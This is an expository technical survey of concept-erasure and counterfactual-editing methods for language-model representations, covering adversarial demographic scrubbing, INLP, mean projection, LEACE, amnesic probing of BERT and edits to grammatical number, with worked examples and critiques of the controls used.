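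These figures are less precise than they look. Each author in the collection contributed up to 1,000 tweets, so the 10,000 held-out tweets may come from only a few dozen people, and an accuracy a few points above or below 50% could partly reflect who those people were. The blog results have the same limitation. Age transferred to blogs only from the encoder trained to hide it, which is odd and needs to be repeated with other bloggers before anyone relies on it.

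If an attacker is trained on tweets and tested on hotel reviews, the test shows only whether the rule it learned from tweets carries over. The reviews may encode age in a different way, which a new attacker trained on reviews would find. The old attacker's failure on new texts therefore doesn't show that their representations are guarded. A full out-of-sample test would train a new attacker on representations of texts by some new authors, test it on texts by other new authors, and repeat this for each kind of text that matters.

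Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the 2018 study had found its largest leak, 63.1% for the mention task. Author recognition is a less likely explanation for that leak because the race tweets came from a collection with 2.8 million users. A sample of 176,000 should contain relatively few repeated authors, unless the filtering concentrated it on a small group. The attack on race had also remained effective on 166,000 unseen tweets. Since the labels came partly from the wording, dialect features should predict them throughout that collection. These experiments don't show how well the attackers would do on tweets whose authors had stated their own race.

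The 2019 follow-up leaves the 2018 study's main finding intact, as Barrett and colleagues say. Even if everything the gender attacker learned was an accident of the sample, the adversary was trained on the same sample and still scored about 50%, while the attacker scored 58.5%. The adversary's failure was therefore a poor indicator of what the encoder had kept. The follow-up does establish that a leak within one sample does not show that the encoder carries information that would reveal the gender or age of people outside that sample. A sample-specific leak is still a privacy problem, because someone who holds labelled texts by the same people can exploit it. But a claim that a model will treat new job applicants unfairly needs evidence from new people.

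### Later adversarial methods

Later researchers have brought leakage much closer to chance. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) replaced the LSTM with BERT and added a small network, the scrubber, to clean its output. The main loss rewards the scrubber when the adversary gives every group a similar probability, rather than when the adversary is wrong. This removes the incentive to reverse the signs in the toy case above, because reversing them makes the adversary wrong but leaves it just as confident.

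Another experiment used a loss that penalises the adversary's probability for the correct group. With two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary choose the opposite group, which is the same sign reversal as in the toy case. A new probe could still recover the attribute.

The probes are scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 50 for guessing here. With the loss that rewards uncertainty, a newly trained probe's score fell from 68.6 to 48.6 for gender and from 59.0 to 50.5 for age. For race it fell from 81.7 to 58.2, so race still leaked. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues offer a proof that their method converges without leaking, but it assumes an adversary that always reaches the best possible accuracy, and leakage arises when that assumption fails.

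The remaining leak looks larger with stronger attackers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attacked each representation with several non-linear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. They used the same source of race-labelled tweets and a BERT model fine-tuned for each task. Even after the best of the earlier methods, a group that included the 2021 scrubber, the classifiers could still predict race with accuracy 13 points above chance for sentiment and 12 points above for mentions. A direct comparison with the scrubber's 58.2 is uncertain because the set-ups differ, but one would expect the best of several attackers to reach a higher figure.

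Akbari and colleagues brought attackers' accuracy down to about chance with their own method, without adversarial training. The method directly reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. The measure is zero only when the two are independent, but it has to be estimated from a finite sample, so their evidence that the attribute is guarded is still that the attackers they trained failed to recover it.

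*BLIND* (2022), which presents a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, reports that an early attempt at adversarial training proved "highly unstable and impractical". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes erasure with non-linear adversaries as often incomplete. Linear erasure edits a finished representation instead of training against an adversary, and some versions guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this guarantee, which covers the data used to fit the eraser, does not automatically extend to unseen data, and that a non-linear attacker may still recover the attribute.

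## Removing linguistic properties from BERT, with random directions as the control

Researchers also use erasure to find out what information a trained model relies on. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. To pick the right noun, for example, BERT might first need to represent that the missing word is a noun. Adversarial training could not test this, because it changes the encoder under study and can leave the attribute recoverable, as it did with the tweets. So they left BERT's weights unchanged. They took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a token, projected out the part of speech, passed the result to the layer that scores words, and counted how many more words BERT got wrong.

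They called the method *amnesic probing* and applied it to six properties: a word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence (41 labels), its fine-grained part of speech (45 labels), its coarse part of speech (12 labels), its named-entity type (such as person or place), whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. They measured the damage by word accuracy (how often BERT's top guess is right) and by the KL divergence between its predictions before and after the edit. Neither measures locality, because every word has a part of speech and so there are no unrelated tokens to test on. The evidence on locality has to come from control experiments.

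### Iterative nullspace projection

The erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations. It has one weight vector per class, and these form the rows of a matrix W.
2. Find the nullspace of W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. The classifier gives all of them the same scores, so it can't tell them apart.
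3. Project every representation onto that nullspace. For a single weight vector, this is the projection from the first section.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat.

The rounds end when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues stopped when accuracy was within one percentage point of that baseline. The result is a single matrix that deletes all the directions at once.

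Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Ten rounds of INLP lowered its accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds lowered it to 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds, because INLP removes only what linear classifiers can find. This limitation matters less at BERT's last layer, where the remaining step from hidden state to word scores is also linear.

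### The two controls

As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. If removing the property did more damage than removing random directions, they concluded that its directions mattered for predicting words.

The other control restores the removed property. They attached a 32-number vector to each edited representation, with a different vector for each value of the true label, and retrained only the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop, and if it doesn't, the edit also removed something else. They note that a recovery is not conclusive, because the model may use the labels to make up for other lost information.

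### Results for six properties

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy, unedited (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Property removed (%) | True labels restored (%) | KL, random and property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 | 7.77, 7.77 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 78.3 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 59.5 | 6.10, 7.26 |
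| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 | 66.5 | 0.45, 3.36 |
| Named-entity type | 95 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 60.4 | 0.10, 1.39 |
| Phrase start | 35 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 0.04, 0.13 |

Removing the coarse part of speech gave the clearest result, lowering word accuracy by 24 points, compared with about 2 for random directions. The errors also look like those of a model that has lost part-of-speech information. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". At 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, its noun and verb guesses rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage would not obviously produce this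 pattern, and removing random directions left accuracy on determiners at 84%.

We can't learn anything about BERT from the row for grammatical relations. Each round adds one direction per class to the count, so 20 rounds with 41 classes give 820 directions, more than the 768 entries in the vector. Removing 820 random directions leaves nothing of the vector, so the output layer makes the same guess for every token. That guess is right 4.7% of the time, and accuracy after INLP was also 4.7%.

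Restoring the labels pushed accuracy above its original level for five of the six properties. This control gives BERT the true part of speech of a hidden word, which it otherwise lacks. The fair comparison is therefore an unedited BERT with the same labels and retraining, rather than the original 57%. Elazar and colleagues report this comparison for a parallel series of experiments in which the word to be predicted was visible to BERT. There, labels and retraining added 3 to 4 points to the unedited model's accuracy of 94.1%. The edited model with labels matched that for the coarse part of speech, at 97.3%, but reached only 92.7% for the fine version and 73.8% for grammatical relations.

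The researchers also erased properties from earlier layers and let BERT compute the remaining layers. When the words were visible, the coarse part of speech largely came back. After they removed it from any of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Later layers may have recovered it from non-linear traces, or from BERT's special marker tokens, which the researchers did not edit.

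### Probe accuracy and importance

Probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but removing them barely affected BERT's performance. Removing grammatical relations reduced performance the most, even though they had the lowest probe accuracy. In the experiments with visible words, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties was close to zero (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

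The correlation is weak support for that conclusion. With six properties, only a correlation above roughly 0.8 would be statistically significant. Raw probe accuracy is also hard to compare across properties, because always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities and 11% for grammatical relations. Ranking the properties by the probe's margin over that baseline instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy.

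The number of deleted directions predicts the damage even better. In both series of experiments, ranking the six properties by directions removed gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy lost. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the edits removed such different amounts. Phrase boundaries remain the best example of information that a probe finds and the model seems not to need, but removing them also deleted the fewest directions.

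### Why INLP removes more than the property

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to the classifier. INLP usually trains a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between two classes. The points next to the gap determine its direction, and the rest of the data has little or no influence.

Suppose the hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 4) belong to plural words, and (−1, 0) and (−1, −4) to singular ones. The widest gap between the two groups is from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the classifier's direction is the first coordinate. After the projection removes that coordinate, the second still distinguishes (0, 4) from (0, −4), and a new classifier gets three of the four states right. Another round removes the second coordinate too, which leaves all four states at (0, 0) and erases any other information they encoded.

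Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose an alternative, *mean projection*, which removes the direction between the class averages. Here the averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Projecting out the direction (1, 2) turns each class into the same pair of points, (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4), so no classifier can separate the classes, and one dimension of other information remains.

On the GloVe test, mean projection did in one step what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. The comparison also explained why Ravfogel and colleagues had found that removing gender with INLP improved the word vectors. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and the human similarity judgements in SimLex-999 had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. After mean projection it stayed at 0.373, but adding random projections produced the same improvement as INLP. The gain therefore had nothing to do with gender, and INLP's later rounds had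 been acting much like random projections. The gain is still a locality failure, because the edit changed something unrelated to gender.

### Equal means and LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear erasure is perfect if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Perfect erasure means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any loss function that is convex in the classifier's scores, such as cross-entropy.

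If all the class means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average convex loss than the best constant prediction. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, and for a convex loss, the average loss is at least as high as the loss at the average score. Replacing each vector with its class mean therefore never raises the classifier's average loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes every input the same, so the prediction is constant. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can lower the cross-entropy by giving a little weight to the difference. The means are equal exactly when every entry of the representation has zero covariance with every class label.

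The theorem covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose one class has the values 1, 1 and −2 and the other has −1, −1 and 2. Both means are zero, so a classifier trained with cross-entropy learns a weight of zero. But a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six values correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note this weakness in mean projection, where a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class.

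Many linear edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that moves the representations least, in mean squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state. The matrix W *whitens* the data, or rescales them to have the same variance in every direction and no correlations between entries. P keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the labels, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale before the subtraction. The formula uses only averages and covariances, so LEACE doesn't require training any classifiers. For *k* classes, it removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions.

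The four states from the previous example show the difference:

| Original state | Class | After two INLP rounds | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | plural | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| (1, 4) | plural | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 0) | singular | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, −4) | singular | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| Mean squared distance moved | – | 9 | 8.2 | 5 |

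Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the tags better than the baseline. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed where BERT appeared to use part of speech. INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

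In larger models, they also removed part of speech from the input to every layer at once. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An earlier method called SAL, which also makes the means equal, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing from word frequencies alone (2.90). Both edits completely erase the property for linear classifiers, but SAL increased the loss by more than twice as much. So even when an edit erases a property completely, the resulting damage may not measure how much the model used that property.

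Equal class means do not stop a non-linear classifier either. If one class takes the values 1 and −1 equally often and the other is always 0, both means are zero, but the absolute value separates the classes perfectly. In the GloVe test, a neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Later non-linear erasure methods aim for narrower guarantees.

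### The 2025 rerun

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments for the three properties whose data they could obtain. The results below are for hidden words, which the unedited model predicted with 57.0% accuracy.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Property removed (%) | Random directions removed (%) | True labels restored (%) | KL, property removed |
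|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 738 | 17.0 | 9.2 | 62.0 | 5.75 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 1.45 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 48.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 | 0.74 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 900 | 13.9 | 4.7 | 64.0 | 6.08 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 34.2 | 56.7 | 67.0 | 2.09 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 66.8 | 1.37 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 33.3 | 54.3 | 64.6 | 3.10 |
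| | Mean projection | 12 | 48.6 | 56.9 | 65.1 | 0.86 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 64.8 | 0.50 |

All three properties still matter, but much less than they appeared to with INLP. The loss from removing the coarse part of speech is 24 points with INLP, but only 8 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Less thorough erasure explains little of this difference. For the fine part of speech, both newer methods reduced probe accuracy from 78% to about 16%, close to the 13% from always guessing the most common tag.

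For grammatical relations and fine-grained part of speech, INLP did less damage than random removal. Much of this difference comes from the control, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take it as a failure of INLP. The random edit removed far more than the INLP edit it was supposed to match. Deleting 738 random directions from a space of 768 leaves 30 dimensions, and deleting 900 leaves none. INLP's directions overlapped so heavily that it reduced the dimensions of the data by only 425 and 440, out of 760.

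This also helps explain why the rerun did not reproduce the original finding for fine-grained part of speech. In the original experiment, the control removed 675 random directions, which left 93 dimensions and a word accuracy of 25%. The rerun needed more rounds of INLP, so its control removed every dimension.

The label control is better evidence for the newer methods. For fine part of speech, accuracy returned to 67.0% after mean projection and 64.0% after INLP, so INLP had removed information that the labels could not restore. For coarse part of speech, the gap is half a point, too small to interpret from a single run.

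### Are random directions a fair comparison?

The random control has the opposite problem when few directions are removed, because almost any edit that has an effect will pass it. Deleting 12 random directions lowered BERT's score by a tenth of a point. Rozanova and colleagues had the same problem in their inference task, where the properties had only two or three classes.

The rerun reports the cosine similarity between hidden states before and after each edit, which allows a fairer comparison. For an orthogonal projection, the square of the cosine is the share of a state's squared length that survives. Removing 12 random directions took away about 2% of the squared length, while removing the 12 directions that mean projection found for the coarse part of speech took away about 23%. The sizes are much closer for INLP, whose 240 directions for the same property accounted for about 44%, compared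 with about 31% for 240 random ones. Removing the INLP directions led to a drop of 24 points, compared with 3 for the random ones, and the difference in size probably doesn't explain all of that gap.

Elazar and colleagues also ran a harder control, which they report only in an appendix. They gave each word an arbitrary label, trained classifiers to predict it, and removed the directions these classifiers found. This did more damage than removing random directions, so removing directions that a classifier has learned is more harmful whatever the property. Removing the linguistic properties did even more damage. The researchers consider this control unsuitable because it erases the identity of words, which BERT needs for its task. But that makes the control more severe, so comparing against it gives better evidence than comparing against random directions.

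A null result, such as the one for phrase boundaries, is also less convincing when the edit is small. Erasing even the correct answer had changed little in most of Rozanova and colleagues' models, so they tried the reverse edit, *mnestic probing*, which keeps the directions found by the classifiers and deletes all the others. Accuracy rose steeply when they kept the directions for the correct answer, and almost as steeply with those for the relation between the two swapped words. Keeping the directions for whether the sentence preserves or reverses that relation raised accuracy not much faster than keeping random ones. Mnestic probing thus distinguished these last two features, which had both looked unused under ordinary erasure. Only the speed of the recovery is informative, because accuracy eventually recovers with any set of directions.

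### Features that correlate with the property

A classifier trained to detect a property can also use features that don't encode it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that this can happen even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes the property and the second encodes the answer to some task. Two states, (1, 1) and (3, −1), have the property, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) lack it. The first coordinate alone separates the classes with a gap of 2, but the diagonal direction (1, 1) separates them with a gap of 2.83, so a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap, learns the diagonal direction.

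Projecting out the diagonal moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). A task classifier that reads only the second coordinate classified all four states correctly before the projection, but it can't classify these two afterward. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used the property.

The paper's experiments produced the same false positive in trained models. The researchers trained task classifiers on data in which the property never varied, so that they would not learn to use it, and then applied INLP. One task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever the property and the answer were correlated in the data used for INLP, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing. On tweets, with gender or race as the property, accuracy fell below 60%.

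Stopping INLP early does not avoid the problem. In a synthetic task where the property and the answer agreed 80% of the time, the researchers stopped INLP as soon as task accuracy began to drop. INLP had still made the classifier depend on a property it had previously ignored, so changing the property in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Mean projection and LEACE would handle the four-state example correctly because the two class means differ only in the first coordinate, but they can't solve the problem in general. If the property and the answer agree in 80% of cases, the class means also differ in the second coordinate, and perfect linear erasure has to change that coordinate too. Completeness and locality then conflict for any method. Restoring the labels may not reveal the damage, since a label that agrees with the answer 80% of the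 time will by itself bring back much of the lost accuracy.

Balancing the data can remove an accidental correlation, as Elazar and Goldberg did with their tweets, but this is hardly possible for parts of speech. "The" is always a determiner, so erasing its part of speech also erases part of what distinguishes it from "rotate". BERT's large losses on determiners and conjunctions may therefore come from missing grammar or from missing information about a few very common words, and neither removing random directions nor restoring the labels can show which.

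## Changing grammatical number inside a language model

Grammatical number avoids part of this problem because English grammar determines in advance which predictions an edit should change. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb agrees with "skater". If an edit makes a model treat the subject as plural, "are" should become more likely than "is", and other verbs should switch too, such as from "seems" to "seem". But the relative probabilities of "is" and "seems" should stay about the same.

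Number also has just two values in English, so researchers can switch it from one to the other instead of erasing it. A model without number information would be undecided between "is" and "are", but general damage could also cause this. Damage is a less likely explanation if the model reliably chooses the wrong form. Researchers call this switch a *counterfactual* edit because it is meant to produce the hidden state that the model would have computed if a singular subject had been plural.

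### AlterRep

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a counterfactual edit called AlterRep. It starts from the directions that INLP finds, which are at right angles to each other. A hidden state *h* is the sum of its components along these directions and a remainder, h_N, which the edit leaves alone. AlterRep gives every component the sign of the desired class and multiplies it by a strength α. For directions *w* of length 1,

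h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

Suppose a hidden state has components 3 and −1 along two directions. With α = 1, the negative edit changes these to −3 and −1, flipping the sign of the first component and leaving the second unchanged. With α = 4, they become −12 and −4. In both cases, all of INLP's classifiers predict the negative class if their boundaries pass through the origin, as the proof assumes. This guarantee applies only to the classifiers, so BERT may still respond differently.

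Ravfogel and colleagues edited whether BERT treats a word as part of a relative clause, rather than number itself, and used the number of a verb to measure the effect. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If BERT treated the verb as inside the clause, BERT should make it agree with "officers". The positive edit, which marks the verb as inside, should therefore make the wrong form, "are", more likely, and the negative edit should make it less likely. The researchers measured this by the error probability, which is the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are".

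They edited the missing verb's hidden state one layer at a time, using eight directions and α = 4. Before the edit, the error probability was 8%. The positive edit raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. The negative edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the low starting probability left little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, the negative edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points.

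Only edits to the middle layers had these effects, although a probe could detect relative clauses with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the word embeddings. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less strongly. This suggests that BERT represents the different types in partly the same way.

### What the AlterRep controls covered

All the verbs in the INLP training sentences were in the past tense. Verbs such as "liked" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the classifiers could not learn verb agreement by mistake. The training data also included sentences without relative clauses, such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", that used the same words as the relative clauses. This discouraged the classifiers from learning which words tend to occur in relative clauses.

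The researchers then applied the edit to two kinds of sentences where it should make no difference. Some, such as "The officer ___ nice", have no relative clause. In others, such as "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", both nouns are plural, so the verb is plural whether or not it belongs to the clause. The error probability did not change significantly in either kind. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, errors also increased in sentences without relative clauses, so the edit was local only up to a certain strength.

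They also repeated the edit with ten random eight-dimensional subspaces. In the standard BERT model, these random edits caused very small changes that did not follow the predicted pattern. Smaller versions of BERT were more sensitive to random edits. In the smallest, which has two layers, the learned directions never produced more of the predicted change than random ones did.

The control sentences test locality on other inputs, but they may make the edit look more local than it was. An increase in error probability from 8% to 22% adds about 1.2 to the log-odds of the wrong form. The same addition raises an error probability of 1% to only about 3%. If BERT was already very confident in the easy control sentences, an equally large disturbance would barely have changed their error probabilities. Comparing log-odds would avoid this problem. The error probability also covers only "is" and "are",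 so it would not change if the edit made BERT prefer "danced" to both.

### Reversing the number of the subject

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, edited number directly. They used INLP to find *k* directions that separate singular from plural subjects, and moved each hidden state along them:

h′ = h − α Σ (b·h) b

The sum covers the *k* directions *b*, which are again at right angles to each other and of length 1. With α = 1 the edit erases number, and with α = 2 it is an exact reflection. The effect was largest with α = 5 and *k* = 8, which multiplies each component by −4. AlterRep with α = 4 also multiplies the components it flips by −4, but it leaves the sign of the others unchanged.

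Hao and Linzen hid the main verb and checked whether BERT gave the correct form, "is" or "are", the higher probability. Accuracy should fall to about 50% if the edit erases number, and to nearly zero if it reverses number. At layer 8, accuracy was 91.7% before the edit, 15.4% after editing all the tokens in the sentence, and 57.5% after editing only the subject.

The difference came from whether other words also reveal the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and editing it at any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is singular too. Editing the subject, alone or together with "admires", had no effect on such sentences, apparently because BERT had spread the information to other tokens as well.

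At layers 10 to 12, even editing every token had no effect at first. Hao and Linzen had learned the directions from subjects, so they learned new ones from the position of the missing verb. With these, the edit at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. The first result alone would have suggested that BERT's last layers do not use a linear encoding of number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) had already found a similar separation using erasure. Erasing directions learned from nouns did not affect BERT's predictions for missing verbs, and neither did erasing directions learned from verbs when this was done at the nouns.

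Hao and Linzen obtained similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random weights. They conclude that a linear encoding fully determines how BERT conjugates verbs, at least in the sentences they tested, which follow a few templates. They acknowledge that other factors could influence the verb in natural text.

### The check on words without number

They also tested locality by applying the edit to number-neutral words, their term for all words other than nouns and verbs. BERT's perplexity on those words did not change. The same edit along a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average.

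This contrast depends partly on how far each edit moved the hidden states. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space account for about 1% of a hidden state's squared length on average, or about a tenth of its length. With α = 5, the random edit moves the state by five times that, or about half its length. The size of this move explains how the random edit could do so much damage, even though deleting 12 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point in the 2025 rerun of amnesic probing.

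The number edit moves each state by five times its component in the number subspace. That component may be tiny for an adverb or a preposition, in which case the edit barely moves the state. Hao and Linzen do not report how far the states move.

The test therefore supports the claim that the number subspace holds little that BERT needs for predicting these words. It doesn't show whether a large change of number at the verb's position affects anything else there, such as the ratio of "is" to "seems". The group of number-neutral words is also a little too broad, since it includes words such as "these" and "they", whose predictions an edit to number could legitimately change.

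### Larger models

Later work has found a direction for grammatical number in models that generate text. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. His method starts from a score for the model's preference for plural verbs, the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". The rows of a matrix H are the hidden states for a set of prompts, minus their average, and the rows of J show how the score responds to small changes in each state. A singular value decomposition of HJᵀ then finds, without a probe, the directions along which the states vary and that affect the score.

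A single direction was enough to change number agreement in all six models. Removing it made agreement worse, and flipping it reversed the preference between singular and plural verbs, including in longer generated texts. The score covers only four verb forms, so it measures the intended effect but not locality. Edits have more chances to cause side effects in longer texts. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that steering tense and aspect could work but sometimes changed the topic or made the text degenerate.

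### Four criteria for a number subspace

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure such side effects over many words at once. They defined four criteria for an ideal concept subspace and used the language model's next-word probabilities, not probes, to calculate how well a subspace meets them.

Let H be the hidden state, X the next word and C that word's number, which can be singular, plural or not applicable. A projection P splits the hidden state into H∥, its component in the concept subspace, and H⊥ = PH, everything else. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For number and the hidden state, it is

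I(C; H) = Σ p(c, h) log[p(c, h) / (p(c) p(h))]

where the sum covers all values of both. It is zero if the hidden state reveals nothing about number. The conditional version, I(X; H given C), measures how much the hidden state reveals about the next word beyond its number. If the next word is a singular verb, for instance, the model still has to choose between "walks" and "goes".

A correct erasure need not bring I(C; H⊥) to zero, as Guerner and colleagues show with a toy language. Its only words are "goes", which occurs 70% of the time, and "walk", which occurs 30%. One coordinate of the hidden state encodes number, and the other encodes which verb it is. Erasing the first coordinate is the correct edit, but the second still reveals the number, because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. I(C; H⊥) is therefore still 0.88 bits, which is all the uncertainty about number. An edit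 would have to erase the choice of verb as well to bring it to zero.

They break the correlation by combining the H⊥ of one context with the H∥ of other, randomly chosen contexts and averaging the model's predictions over these combinations. In the toy language, states for "go" and "walk" then both receive a singular component 70% of the time and a plural one 30% of the time. Number no longer depends on the verb, so H⊥ contains no information about number. In the table, I_q denotes information measured in this way.

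Each formula below is a ratio that would equal 1 for an ideal subspace. The values are for grammatical number in English, where the subspace found by LEACE is a single direction.

| Criterion | What it measures | Formula | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Share of number information lost without the subspace | 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Encapsulation | Share of number information in the subspace alone | I_q(C; H∥) / I(C; H) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
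| Containment | Absence of other information from the subspace | 1 − I_q(X; H∥ given C) / I(X; H given C) | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Stability | Share of other information that survives erasure | I_q(X; H⊥ given C) / I(X; H given C) | 1.00 | 1.05 |

*Stability* is the criterion closest to a locality test for erasure. Guerner and colleagues measured it in contexts that call for a present-tense verb, and included 3,000 randomly sampled words that have no number. A value of 1.00 means that the hidden state carries as much information about the next word, apart from its number, as it did before the erasure. Stability was lower for other concepts, at 0.95 for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2 and as low as 0.60 for one of the sentiment concepts tested on restaurant reviews.

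Erasure cannot add information, but the ratio can still exceed 1, as it does for Llama 2 (1.05), because its numerator uses the recombined hidden states and its denominator uses the original ones. The estimates also vary between samples. A stability of 1.00 is therefore good evidence that little information was lost, but it doesn't prove that none was.

Stability also measures how much information the hidden state carries about the next word, so it can miss changes in the predictions themselves. Suppose an edit made a model predict "goes" wherever it had predicted "walks", and vice versa. The hidden state would be just as informative as before, so stability would be 1 even though every one of these predictions had changed. A KL divergence between the original and edited predictions would detect the swap, although a projection is unlikely to cause one so neat.

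Containment is more relevant for edits that flip number. A value of 0.87 means that the number direction alone carries 13% as much information about the choice of word, given its number, as the whole hidden state does. For Llama 2, the figure is 22%. Moving the hidden state along this direction will change the relative probabilities of some words with the same number. So moving along a direction can cause side effects even when erasing it looks harmless.

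Guerner and colleagues also tested a flip. They kept H⊥ and replaced H∥ with components from contexts that had the desired number, then averaged the predictions:

p(x given h⊥, do(C = c)) = Σ p(x given h⊥ + (I − P)g) p(g given c)

Here *g* is a hidden state from a context with number *c*, and I is the identity matrix. In the test, the models chose between two forms of the same verb, such as "walks" and "walk". After the edit, they chose the form with the desired number almost as often as they had chosen the correct form before the edit. The direction alone held only about half of the information about number, so a successful flip is not evidence that an edit has captured the whole concept. The same method failed for French gender.

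### The trade-off between completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues compared six editing methods, using separately trained probes to score completeness, C, and selectivity, S. In sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock", the edits were supposed to change the number of "boy" but not that of "keys". An edit's *reliability* is the harmonic mean of its two scores:

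R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose an edit meant to make a singular subject plural does nothing. If the probe gave singular a probability of 1 before the edit, it still gives plural a probability of 0, so C = 0. Its output for "keys" has not changed, so S = 1. Then R = (2 × 0 × 1) / (0 + 1) = 0, whereas an ordinary average would give the edit a score of 0.5. A weak edit with C = 0.1 and S = 1 gets an R of only 0.18.

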